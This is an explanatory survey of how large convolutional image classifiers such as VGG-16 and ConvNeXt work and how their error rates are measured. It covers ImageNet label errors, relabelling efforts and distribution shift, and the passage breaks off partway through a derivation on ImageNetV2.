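# Verification and reliability assessment of large convolutional image classifiers

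## What is a large convolutional classifier, and why is its reliability hard to establish?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A convolutional neural network is a type of classifier that passes the picture through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic procedure sets the numbers that govern those steps, often tens or hundreds of millions of them, by fitting them to labelled example pictures. Verification of a network means proving that it has a stated property. Reliability assessment means estimating how often it will fail in use. Both are hard for large convolutional networks because of how the networks work.

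### From pixels to a class

VGG-16 is a convenient example because its layout hardly varies from layer to layer. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the network and fixed its input at 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so each input image is 150,528 numbers.

The first operation is convolution. A filter is a small block of weights, here 27 of them (3 × 3 pixels by three colours). The network lays the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the result into a new grid. It then moves the filter one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until the filter has covered the whole picture. The first layer has 64 filters and produces 64 grids, which become the input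 to the next layer's filters. After two layers of 3 × 3 filters, each value depends on a 5 × 5 patch of the original picture, and after three layers on a 7 × 7 patch, so values deep in the network depend on large parts of the picture.

After each convolution, the network applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the layers would together compute a single linear function. VGG-16 also applies max-pooling at five points, keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width of every grid. After all 13 convolutional layers and the final pooling step, the grids have shrunk to 7 × 7 and their number has grown from 64 to 512.

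Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn those 25,088 values into 4,096, then 4,096 again, and finally 1,000. (The first of these layers alone holds about 103 million of the network's 138 million weights.) The last 1,000 numbers are the logits, one raw score per class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

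p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, with logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat". Softmax converts these to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is 2 if the picture shows a dog. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, so proving that a classifier gets a set of images right means proving that the margin is above zero on all of them. Softmax does not ensure that 86.7% is the probability that "dog" is the right answer.

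Designers choose the network's layers, but training sets its weights, which determine what it classifies as a dog. Each training step feeds the network a batch of labelled pictures, computes a penalty for each picture (the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class), uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the penalty, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Simonyan and Zisserman used batches of 256 pictures and 370,000 steps, and training a single network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors.

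### ImageNet and the growth of the networks

The labelled pictures came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators began in 2007. It grew to more than 14 million pictures in about 22,000 categories, labelled by paid online workers. The annual ImageNet contest used 1,000 of the categories, and this subset, ImageNet-1k, became the standard benchmark. It has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Researchers mostly report results on the validation images, as top-1 error (the share of images whose given label is not the classifier's first guess) or top-5 error (the share whose given label is not among its first five guesses). Both measures treat the given labels as correct, although some are wrong.

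Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, but they became dominant in computer vision only after the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet, entered by a Toronto team, won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network has 60 million parameters (weights and added constants) and 650,000 neurons (individual computing units), according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper). The winning entry averaged the outputs of seven networks. A single AlexNet had a somewhat higher error, which Simonyan and Zisserman list as 18.2% on the validation images.

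ResNets, introduced in 2015, made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers by adding the input of each block of layers back to its output. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) revised a ResNet piece by piece to produce the ConvNeXt family, which ranges from 29 million to 350 million parameters. Their changes included larger 7 × 7 filters and fewer ReLU-like steps. The table gives top-1 error on the ImageNet-1k validation images, using figures from Simonyan and Zisserman for the two older networks and from Liu and colleagues for the two newer ones.

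| Network | Year | Parameters | Top-1 error | Training images beyond ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (one network) | 2012 | 60 million | 40.7% | none |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 138 million | 24.4% | none |
| ResNet-152x4 | 2020 | 937 million | 14.6% | the full ImageNet |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2022 | 350 million | 12.2% | the full ImageNet |

Accuracy depends on more than size, as the last two rows suggest. Before changing the design of ResNet-50, a mid-sized ResNet, Liu and colleagues retrained it with newer methods, which raised its top-1 accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Networks with the same architecture can therefore err at different rates, so evidence about reliability applies only to one particular set of weights.

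### Where convolutional networks stand in 2026

Convolutional networks are no longer the only widely used image classifiers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and, in every layer, lets the values for each patch depend on those for all the others, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring values. The paper reported that vision transformers matched the performance of ResNets with roughly a quarter to a half of the computation, and transformers spread quickly after that.

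It is doubtful how much of the gap came from the architecture. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained a purely convolutional network on about 4 billion labelled images and reached 90.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. Comparable transformers reached between 90.2% and 90.45%, and the team estimated that they needed at least as much computation. That estimate slightly favours the convolutional network, because it was tuned for the chips used. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), in a short survey of designs, likewise reports that modern convolutional networks recovered much of the transformers' advantage.

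The largest general-purpose vision models are transformers, while convolutional networks are widely used on small devices. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a transformer with 6.7 billion parameters and a set of convolutional networks, ConvNeXts with 29 to 198 million parameters, that its developers trained to imitate the transformer where computing power is scarce. They chose ConvNeXts because convolutions need few operations, many chips run them well, and engineers know how to store their weights as low-precision numbers. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) found that lightweight convolutional networks dominate low-power microcontrollers. Transformers run on newer accelerators, but on older ones they hit memory limits or need operations that the hardware does not support.

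Medical imaging research also mostly uses convolutional networks. Of the 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 90.6% used convolutional networks and 19.7% used transformers, the latter mostly from 2024 onwards; some used both. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies, and the only designs it names are convolutional. Five of those studies reported regulatory approval for their system. Many products have been approved, but public listings give little detail about their designs. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* counts 1,357 listings of AI-enabled devices at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), of which 780 interpret images or signals.

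### Why ordinary testing falls short

A classifier that is wrong 40% of the time is rarely used outside the laboratory. When the error rate falls to 10%, people begin to rely on it, and the remaining errors start to have consequences. Public evidence of reliability has not always increased with this reliance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, not all of them convolutional, that the FDA had cleared by 2023. Only 46.7% had a reported sample size, and the median among those was 300.

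Software engineers have long experience of checking programs, but little of it carries over to image classifiers. The specification for a routine that sorts a list is that the output must contain the same items as the input, in order, and a machine can check any output against it. There is no such specification for "dog", because nobody has managed to define in terms of pixel values what all pictures of dogs have in common. That is why people train a network to recognise them. Testers have to rely instead on human judgement of one picture at a time, and the resulting set of labelled images doesn't define the right answer for any picture outside it.

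Testing every input is also impossible. Each of the 150,528 values has 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power 150,528 possible pictures, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Most of them are static, but the ones that look like something are still far too many to list. Ordinary programs can have too many inputs to test as well. A routine that adds two 64-bit integers, for example, has 2 to the power 128 possible inputs. In such programs, though, a programmer wrote a modest number of branches, each for a reason, so a tester who tries a few inputs on each branch, along with the boundary cases, has grounds for expecting the remaining inputs to behave alike.

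A network has branches of a sort, since every ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). Once the state of every ReLU and the winning value in each pooling block are fixed, the logits are a linear formula in the pixel values. But n ReLUs allow up to 2 to the power n on/off patterns, and the layer sizes that Simonyan and Zisserman give for VGG-16 imply 13,555,712 ReLUs. Nearly all of these patterns never occur on a real input, because there are only 2 to the power 1,204,224 possible pictures. That hardly helps the tester, because two photographs will almost certainly differ in the state of at least one ReLU. Each test picture therefore exercises its own branch, which no programmer designed.

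The count does not carry over to every modern design. ConvNeXt replaces the ReLU with a smoother curve called GELU, which has no sharp on and off, though this gives a tester no shorter list of cases to work through. (Some engineers change it back: *AdaDINO* (2026) describes a model for small devices that uses ConvNeXt blocks with ReLU, for compatibility with the hardware.)

Classifiers are also harder to repair than conventional programs. When a conventional program fails a test, the programmer can usually trace the failure to a line of code and correct it. A misclassification can't be traced this way because the classifier's logits depend on millions of weights at once, and retraining to correct one answer changes the answers on other pictures. Mathematical proof can in principle cover many inputs together without testing each one, but the computation it requires grows steeply with the size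 of the network.

### Three kinds of error

"How reliable is this classifier?" can mean several things, and a good answer to one may say almost nothing about another.

Reliability usually means the average error on familiar images. A distribution assigns a probability to each possible pair of image and label, and a test set is a collection of labelled images not used in training. If the test images are drawn independently from the distribution of interest, the fraction that the classifier gets wrong estimates its error rate on that whole distribution, and the estimate becomes more precise as the test set grows. This method requires correct labels for the sample but no specification of "dog". The result is an average and holds only for the distribution from which the sample was drawn.

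Users often care about images unlike those in the test set, such as drawings instead of photographs, or photographs taken in fog or with a different camera. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and the original test set cannot measure its effect. *DINOv3* compares two ConvNeXts of the same design and size, one trained conventionally on labelled images and the other trained to imitate the large transformer. On the ImageNet validation images, with corrected labels, the conventionally trained network scored 89.6% and the imitator 88.9%. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, they scored 58.4% and 81.3%, so the network with the slightly higher validation score did far worse on renditions. Part of the explanation may be that renditions were not really new to the imitator, because its teacher had learned from a vast collection of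 web images, but the validation images could not reveal this either.

Even changing the size of the input can affect accuracy. When the developers fed both networks pictures at 512 × 512 pixels instead of 256 × 256, the conventional one fell from 58.4% to 46.6% on ImageNet-R, while the other gained a percentage point. *TinyCNN* (2026) reports that several plant-disease classifiers, small and large, did well on their usual benchmark, but the accuracy of all of them collapsed on a different set of leaf photographs. That second set had only 252 images, which was enough to reveal the collapse but too few to estimate how well the classifiers would do on a farm. Any test on changed images is limited in some similar way, because each kind of change requires new labelled images. Results on drawings, for example, do not show how a classifier will perform in fog.

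Worst-case error near an image is a different matter again. Take one image x that the classifier gets right, and consider every image that differs from it by at most some small amount ε. This set is the perturbation ball around x. Its shape depends on how one measures the difference:

- In the ℓ∞ ball, no single pixel value may change by more than ε, but all of them may change at once.
- In the ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) may not exceed ε, so a large change to a few pixels uses up the same allowance as a tiny change to all of them.

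An adversarial example is an image in the ball that the classifier gets wrong. The worst-case error is the share of test images whose ball contains at least one adversarial example. Each test image lies in its own ball, so the worst-case error cannot be lower than the ordinary error on the same images. It can be much higher, because one adversarial example in a ball is enough, however rare they are.

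Random sampling is a poor way to find out whether an ℓ∞ ball around an image contains an adversarial example. Even if each pixel value can change by at most one step out of 256, which nobody would see, the ball holds up to 3 to the power 150,528 images. A million random draws without a mistake would show that mistakes are uncommon in the ball, not that there are none. A deliberate search works better because an algorithm can use the network's weights to work out which changes lower the margin fastest. If the search finds an adversarial example, that proves the classifier is not robust around that image. If it finds nothing, the image may be safe or the search may have been too weak, and only a proof that covers the whole ball can show which.

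## How is the error rate measured, and how good are the labels?

Nearly every published figure about an image classifier is an estimate of its average error on images like those it was trained on. The estimate can be off because the test set is only a sample and because some of its labels are wrong. On ImageNet, label errors cause far more uncertainty than sampling.

### Sampling error

Let D be the distribution from which images x and their correct labels y come. The population error of a classifier f is the probability that it errs on a random draw from D:

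R(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y)

The estimate of R(f) is the fraction of n test images that the classifier gets wrong, which would differ slightly on another test set of the same size. If the images are independent draws from D, the standard deviation of that fraction (its standard error) is

√( R(1 − R) / n )

For about 95% of test sets, R(f) lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate. If a classifier gets 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images right, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50,000), or 0.18 percentage points, and the 95% interval for accuracy is 80% ± 0.35 points. At 90% accuracy, the margin shrinks to ±0.26 points.

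Small test sets measure accuracy much less precisely. The median test set among FDA-cleared devices that reported a sample size had 300 images, which gives a margin of ±4.5 points at 80% accuracy. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so an estimate of how often a classifier recognises fire engines has a margin of about ±11 points.

The formula also needs independent images, and ImageNet's are not quite independent. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that 34 of the 50 validation pictures of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires. Some validation pictures also appear in the training set. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, counted 797 exact copies, about 1.6% of the validation set. Copies of this kind would normally flatter a classifier, but every one of these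 has a different label in the two sets, so a network that memorised the training label would get the validation image wrong. When Kisel and colleagues left the copies out of the test, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. That is about three times the sampling margin. (Whether a decade of reuse has worn the validation set out is a separate question, which belongs with distribution shift.)

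### Comparing two classifiers

If two classifiers with about 80% accuracy were each tested on a separate set of 50,000 images, their scores would have to differ by 0.5 percentage points before the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Testing both on the same n images allows a more precise comparison, because only images that exactly one classifier gets right affect the difference. If classifier A alone is right on b images and B alone is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n.

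Vasudevan and colleagues give counts for two large transformers on 20,000 validation images. The newer model correctly classified 209 images that the older one got wrong, and misclassified 170 that the older one got right. The difference is 39 images, or 0.195 points, with a standard error of 0.097 points. The 95% interval runs from just above zero to 0.39 points, so there is some evidence that the newer model is better. If each model had got the same score on a separate sample, the margin would have been ±0.26 points, which is larger than the difference.

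A panel of five reviewers then checked the newer model's unfamiliar answers and found that 92 were correct or were for images with problematic labels. That left the newer model with 249 mistakes and the older one with 378, a gap of 0.65 percentage points. Those 92 answers changed the gap by more than twice its sampling margin.

### Where the labels came from

ImageNet's builders took their classes from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and searched the web for pictures of each one. They then showed each picture to paid online workers, with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and asked whether the object was in it. Kisel and colleagues point out that the workers saw no alternative labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes the task as validating a proposed label, which is easier than classifying but more likely to let a wrong label through. For example, a worker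 asked whether a school bus is a passenger car may well say yes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) found a picture of a school bus labelled "passenger car".

The procedure produced systematic errors as well as random ones. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in that class show sunglasses, which have their own class. "Laptop" and "notebook" are also separate classes. Kisel and colleagues recruited an expert to check four classes from the weasel family. The expert found that 68% of the "mink" labels, 44% of the "weasel" labels and 32% of the "polecat" labels were right. Only one of the 50 pictures labeled "black-footed ferret" showed that species. Most of the others showed domestic ferrets, which have no class in ImageNet-1k.

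Many pictures also contain several objects. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard, a mouse and a printer, each with its own class. The official label is usually the search term that retrieved the picture, and top-1 error counts the classes of the other objects as mistakes.

### The human baseline

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a convolutional network with a top-5 error of 4.94% and presented it as the first to surpass human performance on the ImageNet challenge. The human figure of 5.1% came from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and was essentially one person's error on 1,500 test images. That annotator had practised on the validation images and used an interface that showed 13 example pictures beside each class name. A second annotator, who labelled 258 images, had an error of 12.0%.

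With 1,500 images, the 95% interval around 5.1% runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%, so a difference of 0.16 points is too small to show whether the model is better than even that one annotator. The task was also an odd test of vision, because people's mistakes came mainly from confusing similar breeds and species and from forgetting that a class existed. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result does not mean machines are better than people at recognising objects in general.

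Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in 2020. Experts reviewed the predictions of about 70 classifiers and listed the acceptable labels for each image. Shankar's team then scored people and classifiers on multi-label accuracy, the share of images for which the single answer given is one of the acceptable labels. The best human scored 97.3% on 1,000 images, ahead of the classifiers of the time.

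Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the same person with revised labels, and both of their transformers now scored higher overall, at 97.8% and 98.6% against the person's 97.4%. The person was still slightly ahead on objects, with 99.0% against 98.1% and 98.8%, but behind on animals and other organisms, with 95.4% against 97.4% and 98.4%. The sampling margin on 1,000 images is about one point, so the scores on objects are too close to rank.

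### Relabelling the validation set

One way to check the labels is to look again at the images a classifier gets wrong. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes an experiment in which online workers did this for several convolutional networks. If at least four out of five workers agreed with the network's answer, the researchers counted it as right. The top-1 error of ResNet-101 fell to 9.47%, less than half its usual value. But this check can only lower the measured error, because nobody looks again at images where the network's answer matched a wrong label.

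Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set more evenly. They collected candidate labels from six classifiers, chosen from 19 so that their suggestions covered 97.1% of the labels that experts had given to a trial set of 256 images. The team kept the original label without a check when all six classifiers agreed with it, as they did for about half of the images. Five workers judged the candidates for each of the other 24,889 images, and a statistical model combined their answers, allowing for each worker's reliability. The resulting set, called ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the remaining 3,163 images because the workers accepted no label for them.

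Under ReaL, the error of ResNet-50 falls from 23.9% to 17.1%. The original labels, scored as if they were a classifier's answers, have an error of 10.0%. Two large convolutional networks, BiT-L and EfficientNet-L2, have an error of about 9.5%, so their answers match the workers' judgement slightly more often than the original labels do.

Beyer and colleagues also found that classifiers learn biases in how ImageNet was labelled. Pictures of desktop computers usually show a monitor and a keyboard too, so a classifier that chose at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time. VGG-16 matches it 60% of the time and EfficientNet-L2 71%. Part of the fall in top-1 error over the years therefore comes from classifiers getting better at guessing which of several correct labels ImageNet recorded. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86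 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the classifiers tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend heavily on what counts as wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a ResNet-50's probabilities to flag 5,440 suspicious images, and workers rejected the label on 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the validation set. Experts then reviewed a sample of images and found problems with 41% of the flagged ones and 16% of the unflagged ones, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%. That figure includes images where the original label is right but another label also fits. Without those, the same review implies that about 9% of the labels are wrong.

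The panel that Vasudevan and colleagues assembled researched difficult images one by one. For example, it accepted one yellow car as a taxi after identifying a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis. Of 676 apparent mistakes by the older transformer, the panel threw out 298 because the answer was right or unclear, or the label was bad. Most people would not make about 40% of the other 378 mistakes. The older list of acceptable labels came from reviewing earlier classifiers' answers, and a list built this way goes out of date as classifiers improve. It had no entry for 221 of the new model's answers, and in 140 of those cases the answer was right or the original label was bad.

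### ReImageNet

The most thorough relabelling so far is ReImageNet, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators labelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They worked through the classes in 97 groups of related classes, so that nobody had to keep a thousand classes in mind. Before labelling a group, they looked through its pictures, compared them with reference works and wrote a working definition of each class. When the pictures in a class did not fit its official name, the annotators usually changed the name and kept the pictures.

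The annotators then drew a box around each object and labeled it. Software suggested boxes and displayed the 20 most likely classes according to an image-text model (a network trained to match pictures with captions). The annotators could accept or ignore these suggestions. At first they tried to mark every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and the results depended on how hard each person looked. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that a viewer notices straight away. It also occasionally gave several annotators the same images to compare their work, and revised the guidelines as disagreements came up.

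A second pass, still under way at publication, adds suggestions from multimodal language models (general-purpose models that take both text and images). In an earlier trial on difficult images where GPT-4o's label differed from the annotators', the annotators corrected their label or added the model's in about half of the cases, and judged the model wrong in the rest.

The new labels contradict about 12% of the originals. Of the images, 33.3% have more than one valid label, and 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The table gives top-1 accuracy for some of the models tested, excluding that 3.8%. Equivalent classes, such as laptop and notebook, count as the same class under the new labels.

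| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised, convolutional | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised, convolutional | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | supervised, transformer | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |
| SigLIP2-g | image-text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
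| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |

Correcting thousands of labels hardly changes the supervised networks' scores, probably because two effects nearly cancel. A supervised network gains credit for correct answers that the old labels counted as wrong, but loses credit where it had reproduced a wrong label after training on labels with the same faults. The multimodal models learned those faults less strongly, so they lose less credit when the labels are corrected.

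EfficientNet-L2's errors are concentrated on the images whose original label the annotators replaced. These make up 8.6% of the images scored but account for 59% of its errors. Where the annotators accepted the original label, its error is 4.2%, calculated from the counts that Volkov and colleagues report. Every model tested scores below 50% on the relabelled images, however it was trained. Many of these images are probably hard because they show look-alike species or obscure objects, and some of the new labels may also be wrong.

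ReImageNet's annotators are all European, and none is a wildlife expert. The software's suggestions may also have influenced them. A mistaken class definition affects every picture in the class. The project did not relabel the training set.

### Why relabellings disagree

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. But they would agree on about 77% even if each had picked its wrong labels at random, because both accept most labels. Both reject 3,008 labels, while ReImageNet alone rejects 2,402 and ReaL alone rejects 4,448.

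Much of the difference comes from procedure. ReaL's workers could accept only labels that a classifier had suggested, and accepted none for 6% of images, whereas ReImageNet's annotators could choose any class. The two teams also drew class boundaries differently, since ReImageNet's team adapted its definitions to the pictures. Some pictures are impossible to identify, including 30% of the "mink" pictures, which the weasel expert found too blurred, distant or obscured.

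The next table compares four relabellings, using counts from Volkov and colleagues. The last two columns leave out images for which the annotators accepted no label. EVA-02 is the only supervised classifier for which the team published scores under all four.

| Relabelling | Images | More than one label | Original label rejected | Error of EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
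| ReaL | 50,000 | 14.9% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 33.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | 21.6% | 15.3% | 15.3% |

The same classifier's error thus ranges from 3.7% to 15.3%. The choice of images does not explain this range, because EVA-02 scores about 91% on both of the smaller sets with ReImageNet labels.

All four relabellings use multi-label scoring, which is more lenient than single-label scoring because a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels. On ReImageNet's multi-label images, EfficientNet-L2 names one of the valid classes 90.1% of the time, but it names the largest object only 58.3% of the time. The multi-label score may be enough for a user who will accept any object in the picture, but it will mislead a user who needs the main object identified.

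Volkov and colleagues tried to restore a strict test by cropping images to regions that contain exactly one labelled object. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy fell from 90.5% on whole images to 77.3% on these crops. Some of that drop must come from the cropping itself, because the network was trained on whole images and the crops remove some of the context.

### Test sets built from failures

When classifiers began to score very well on ImageNet, researchers built harder test sets by keeping the images that classifiers got wrong. But a classifier's answer also counts as an error when the answer is right and the label is wrong. Guo measured how often this happens by applying this kind of filtering to the ImageNet validation set, whose labels can be checked against ReImageNet and ReaL.

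Sixty-six supervised classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, all missed the same 1,892 images. ReImageNet has a definite assessment for 1,833 of these, and 61% of them have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Under ReaL, the shares are 69% and 15.7%. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of image wanted for a hard test set.

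A short calculation shows why the share is so high. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of images that pass the filter, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that pass it. The share of wrong labels among the images that pass is then

θ = πc / f

Here π is 11.1%, f is about 3.7% and c is about 21%, which gives 61%. Only 1.6% of the correctly labelled images pass, so a wrong label makes an image roughly 12 times as likely to enter the "hard" set. Stricter filters raise the share of wrong labels. The share is 28% among images that a single ResNet-50 misclassifies, and it rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images kept halves. The effect also appears on ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of the validation set. According to the human labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), 67%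 of the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 classifiers miss are mislabelled.

ImageNet-Hard is a published test set of this kind. Its builders kept images that CLIP, an image-text model, misclassified in all 324 zoomed and shifted crops. They removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the rest still had label problems. About half of the final 10,980 images come from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images with a definite verdict have no correct label among the accepted answers. The other half includes sketches and household photographs. One person checked 200 of these images without seeing any model's answers, and judged the label wrong on 41% of the 143 they could decide.

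ImageNet-A's labels were much better. The dataset began with web images that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. The same checker could not decide on 60 of the 200 images checked and found wrong labels on 10% of the rest, about the rate in ImageNet itself. The true share among all 200 could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The human selection probably helped, as did the rule that classifiers could choose among only 200 classes, which rejected many images without favouring the mislabelled ones.

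Some images are hard to classify even when their labels are correct. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassify and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirm as correctly labelled pictures of one object. Thirty-six other models averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

Other test sets that borrow ImageNet's class list may have inherited its errors. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agree, and compared how often their shared answer contradicts the label. They concluded that at least 2,861 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch have wrong labels. But the calculation treats the two models as equally accurate on sketches and photographs. If they make more shared mistakes on sketches, the true number could be lower than 2,861.

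### What survives the label errors

The choice of labels affects absolute error rates much more than sampling error does. The sampling margin for a good classifier on 50,000 images is about a third of a percentage point, while switching to ReaL changes ResNet-50's error by nearly seven points and switching between relabellings changes EVA-02's by more than eleven. A larger test set with labels of the same quality would reduce the sampling margin but not the error caused by the labels. An error rate of 10% on ImageNet is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labels it refers to and whether naming a secondary object counts as correct.

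Label errors affect rankings less, because most of them affect all classifiers alike. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers and found their order largely unchanged after correcting the labels they had confirmed as wrong. On ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet half, Guo rescored 103 models against only the classes that people had found in each picture, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) used software to classify the mistakes of 962 models. Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors, yet models with higher top-1 accuracy on the original labels still had a smaller proportion of severe errors.

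The ranking nearly reversed, however, when Northcutt and colleagues tested only the images whose labels they had replaced. NASNet, a large convolutional network, dropped from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger networks learn the labelling errors more thoroughly. The method may also explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 picked out these images and proposed the replacement labels, which would favour similar networks, and ResNet-50 itself came second. The researchers estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the whole test if the share of such images rose from about 3% to 9%, a share that is plausible for a company's own hastily labelled data.

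Relabelling the images can also change how differently trained models rank. On the original labels, EfficientNetV2 ranks third among the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, narrowly ahead of the image-text models. On ReImageNet's labels it ranks fifth, behind two of them. It had led those two by 0.33 and 1.25 points on the original labels, and the larger lead is several times the sampling margin.

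## Does accuracy hold on new kinds of images?

The images a classifier is used on rarely come from the same distribution as the ImageNet validation images. To measure the effect of this difference, researchers have built test sets that differ slightly or greatly from ImageNet. Most classifiers lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy even on a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as ImageNet.

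### A second validation set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to check whether years of reuse had made the original validation set a less reliable test. Researchers try designs and training settings on the same 50,000 images and keep whatever scores best, so some of the progress since 2012 might reflect quirks of those images.

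The team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's. As with ImageNet, paid online workers then picked out the pictures that belonged to each class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The workers also judged some of the original validation images, so the team could estimate the spread of selection frequencies in each ImageNet class. The team then drew ten new pictures per class with a matching spread, 10,000 in all, and removed wrong labels by hand.

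ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% on the original images to 67.0% on the new ones, AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, the most accurate network tested, from 82.9% to 72.2%. A straight line predicts the new accuracy closely:

acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2%

For ResNet-152 this gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, which is 0.3 points below the measured figure.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set, D the distribution it came from, and S′ and D′ their new counterparts. The rise in error is then

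err(S′) − err(S) = [err(D) − err(S)] + [err(D′) − err(D)] + [err(S′) − err(D′)]

- The adaptivity gap, err(D) − err(S), is the amount by which tuning on S makes a classifier look better than it is.
- The distribution gap, err(D′) − err(D), is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images.
- The generalisation gap, err(S′) − err(D′), is the sampling error of the new test set.

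Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, since the 95% margin on 10,000 images is at most one point. The adaptivity and distribution gaps cannot be separated for a single classifier, because nobody can measure err(D), but comparing many classifiers helps. Later networks had been through more rounds of tuning on S. If tuning had inflated their scores, their lead over older networks should shrink on new images, giving the line a slope below 1. The measured slope is 1.11, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.19. PNASNet leads ResNet-152 by 4.6 points on the old images and by 5.2 on the new ones. The rankings also barely changed, with ResNet-152 in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th on both sets.

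This doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. If tuning had flattered all the networks equally, the line would sit lower but keep its slope. Harder images can also raise the slope, as Recht and colleagues illustrate with a simple model. Each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

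Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹, known as the probit transform, to the accuracies on two test sets gives an exact straight line:

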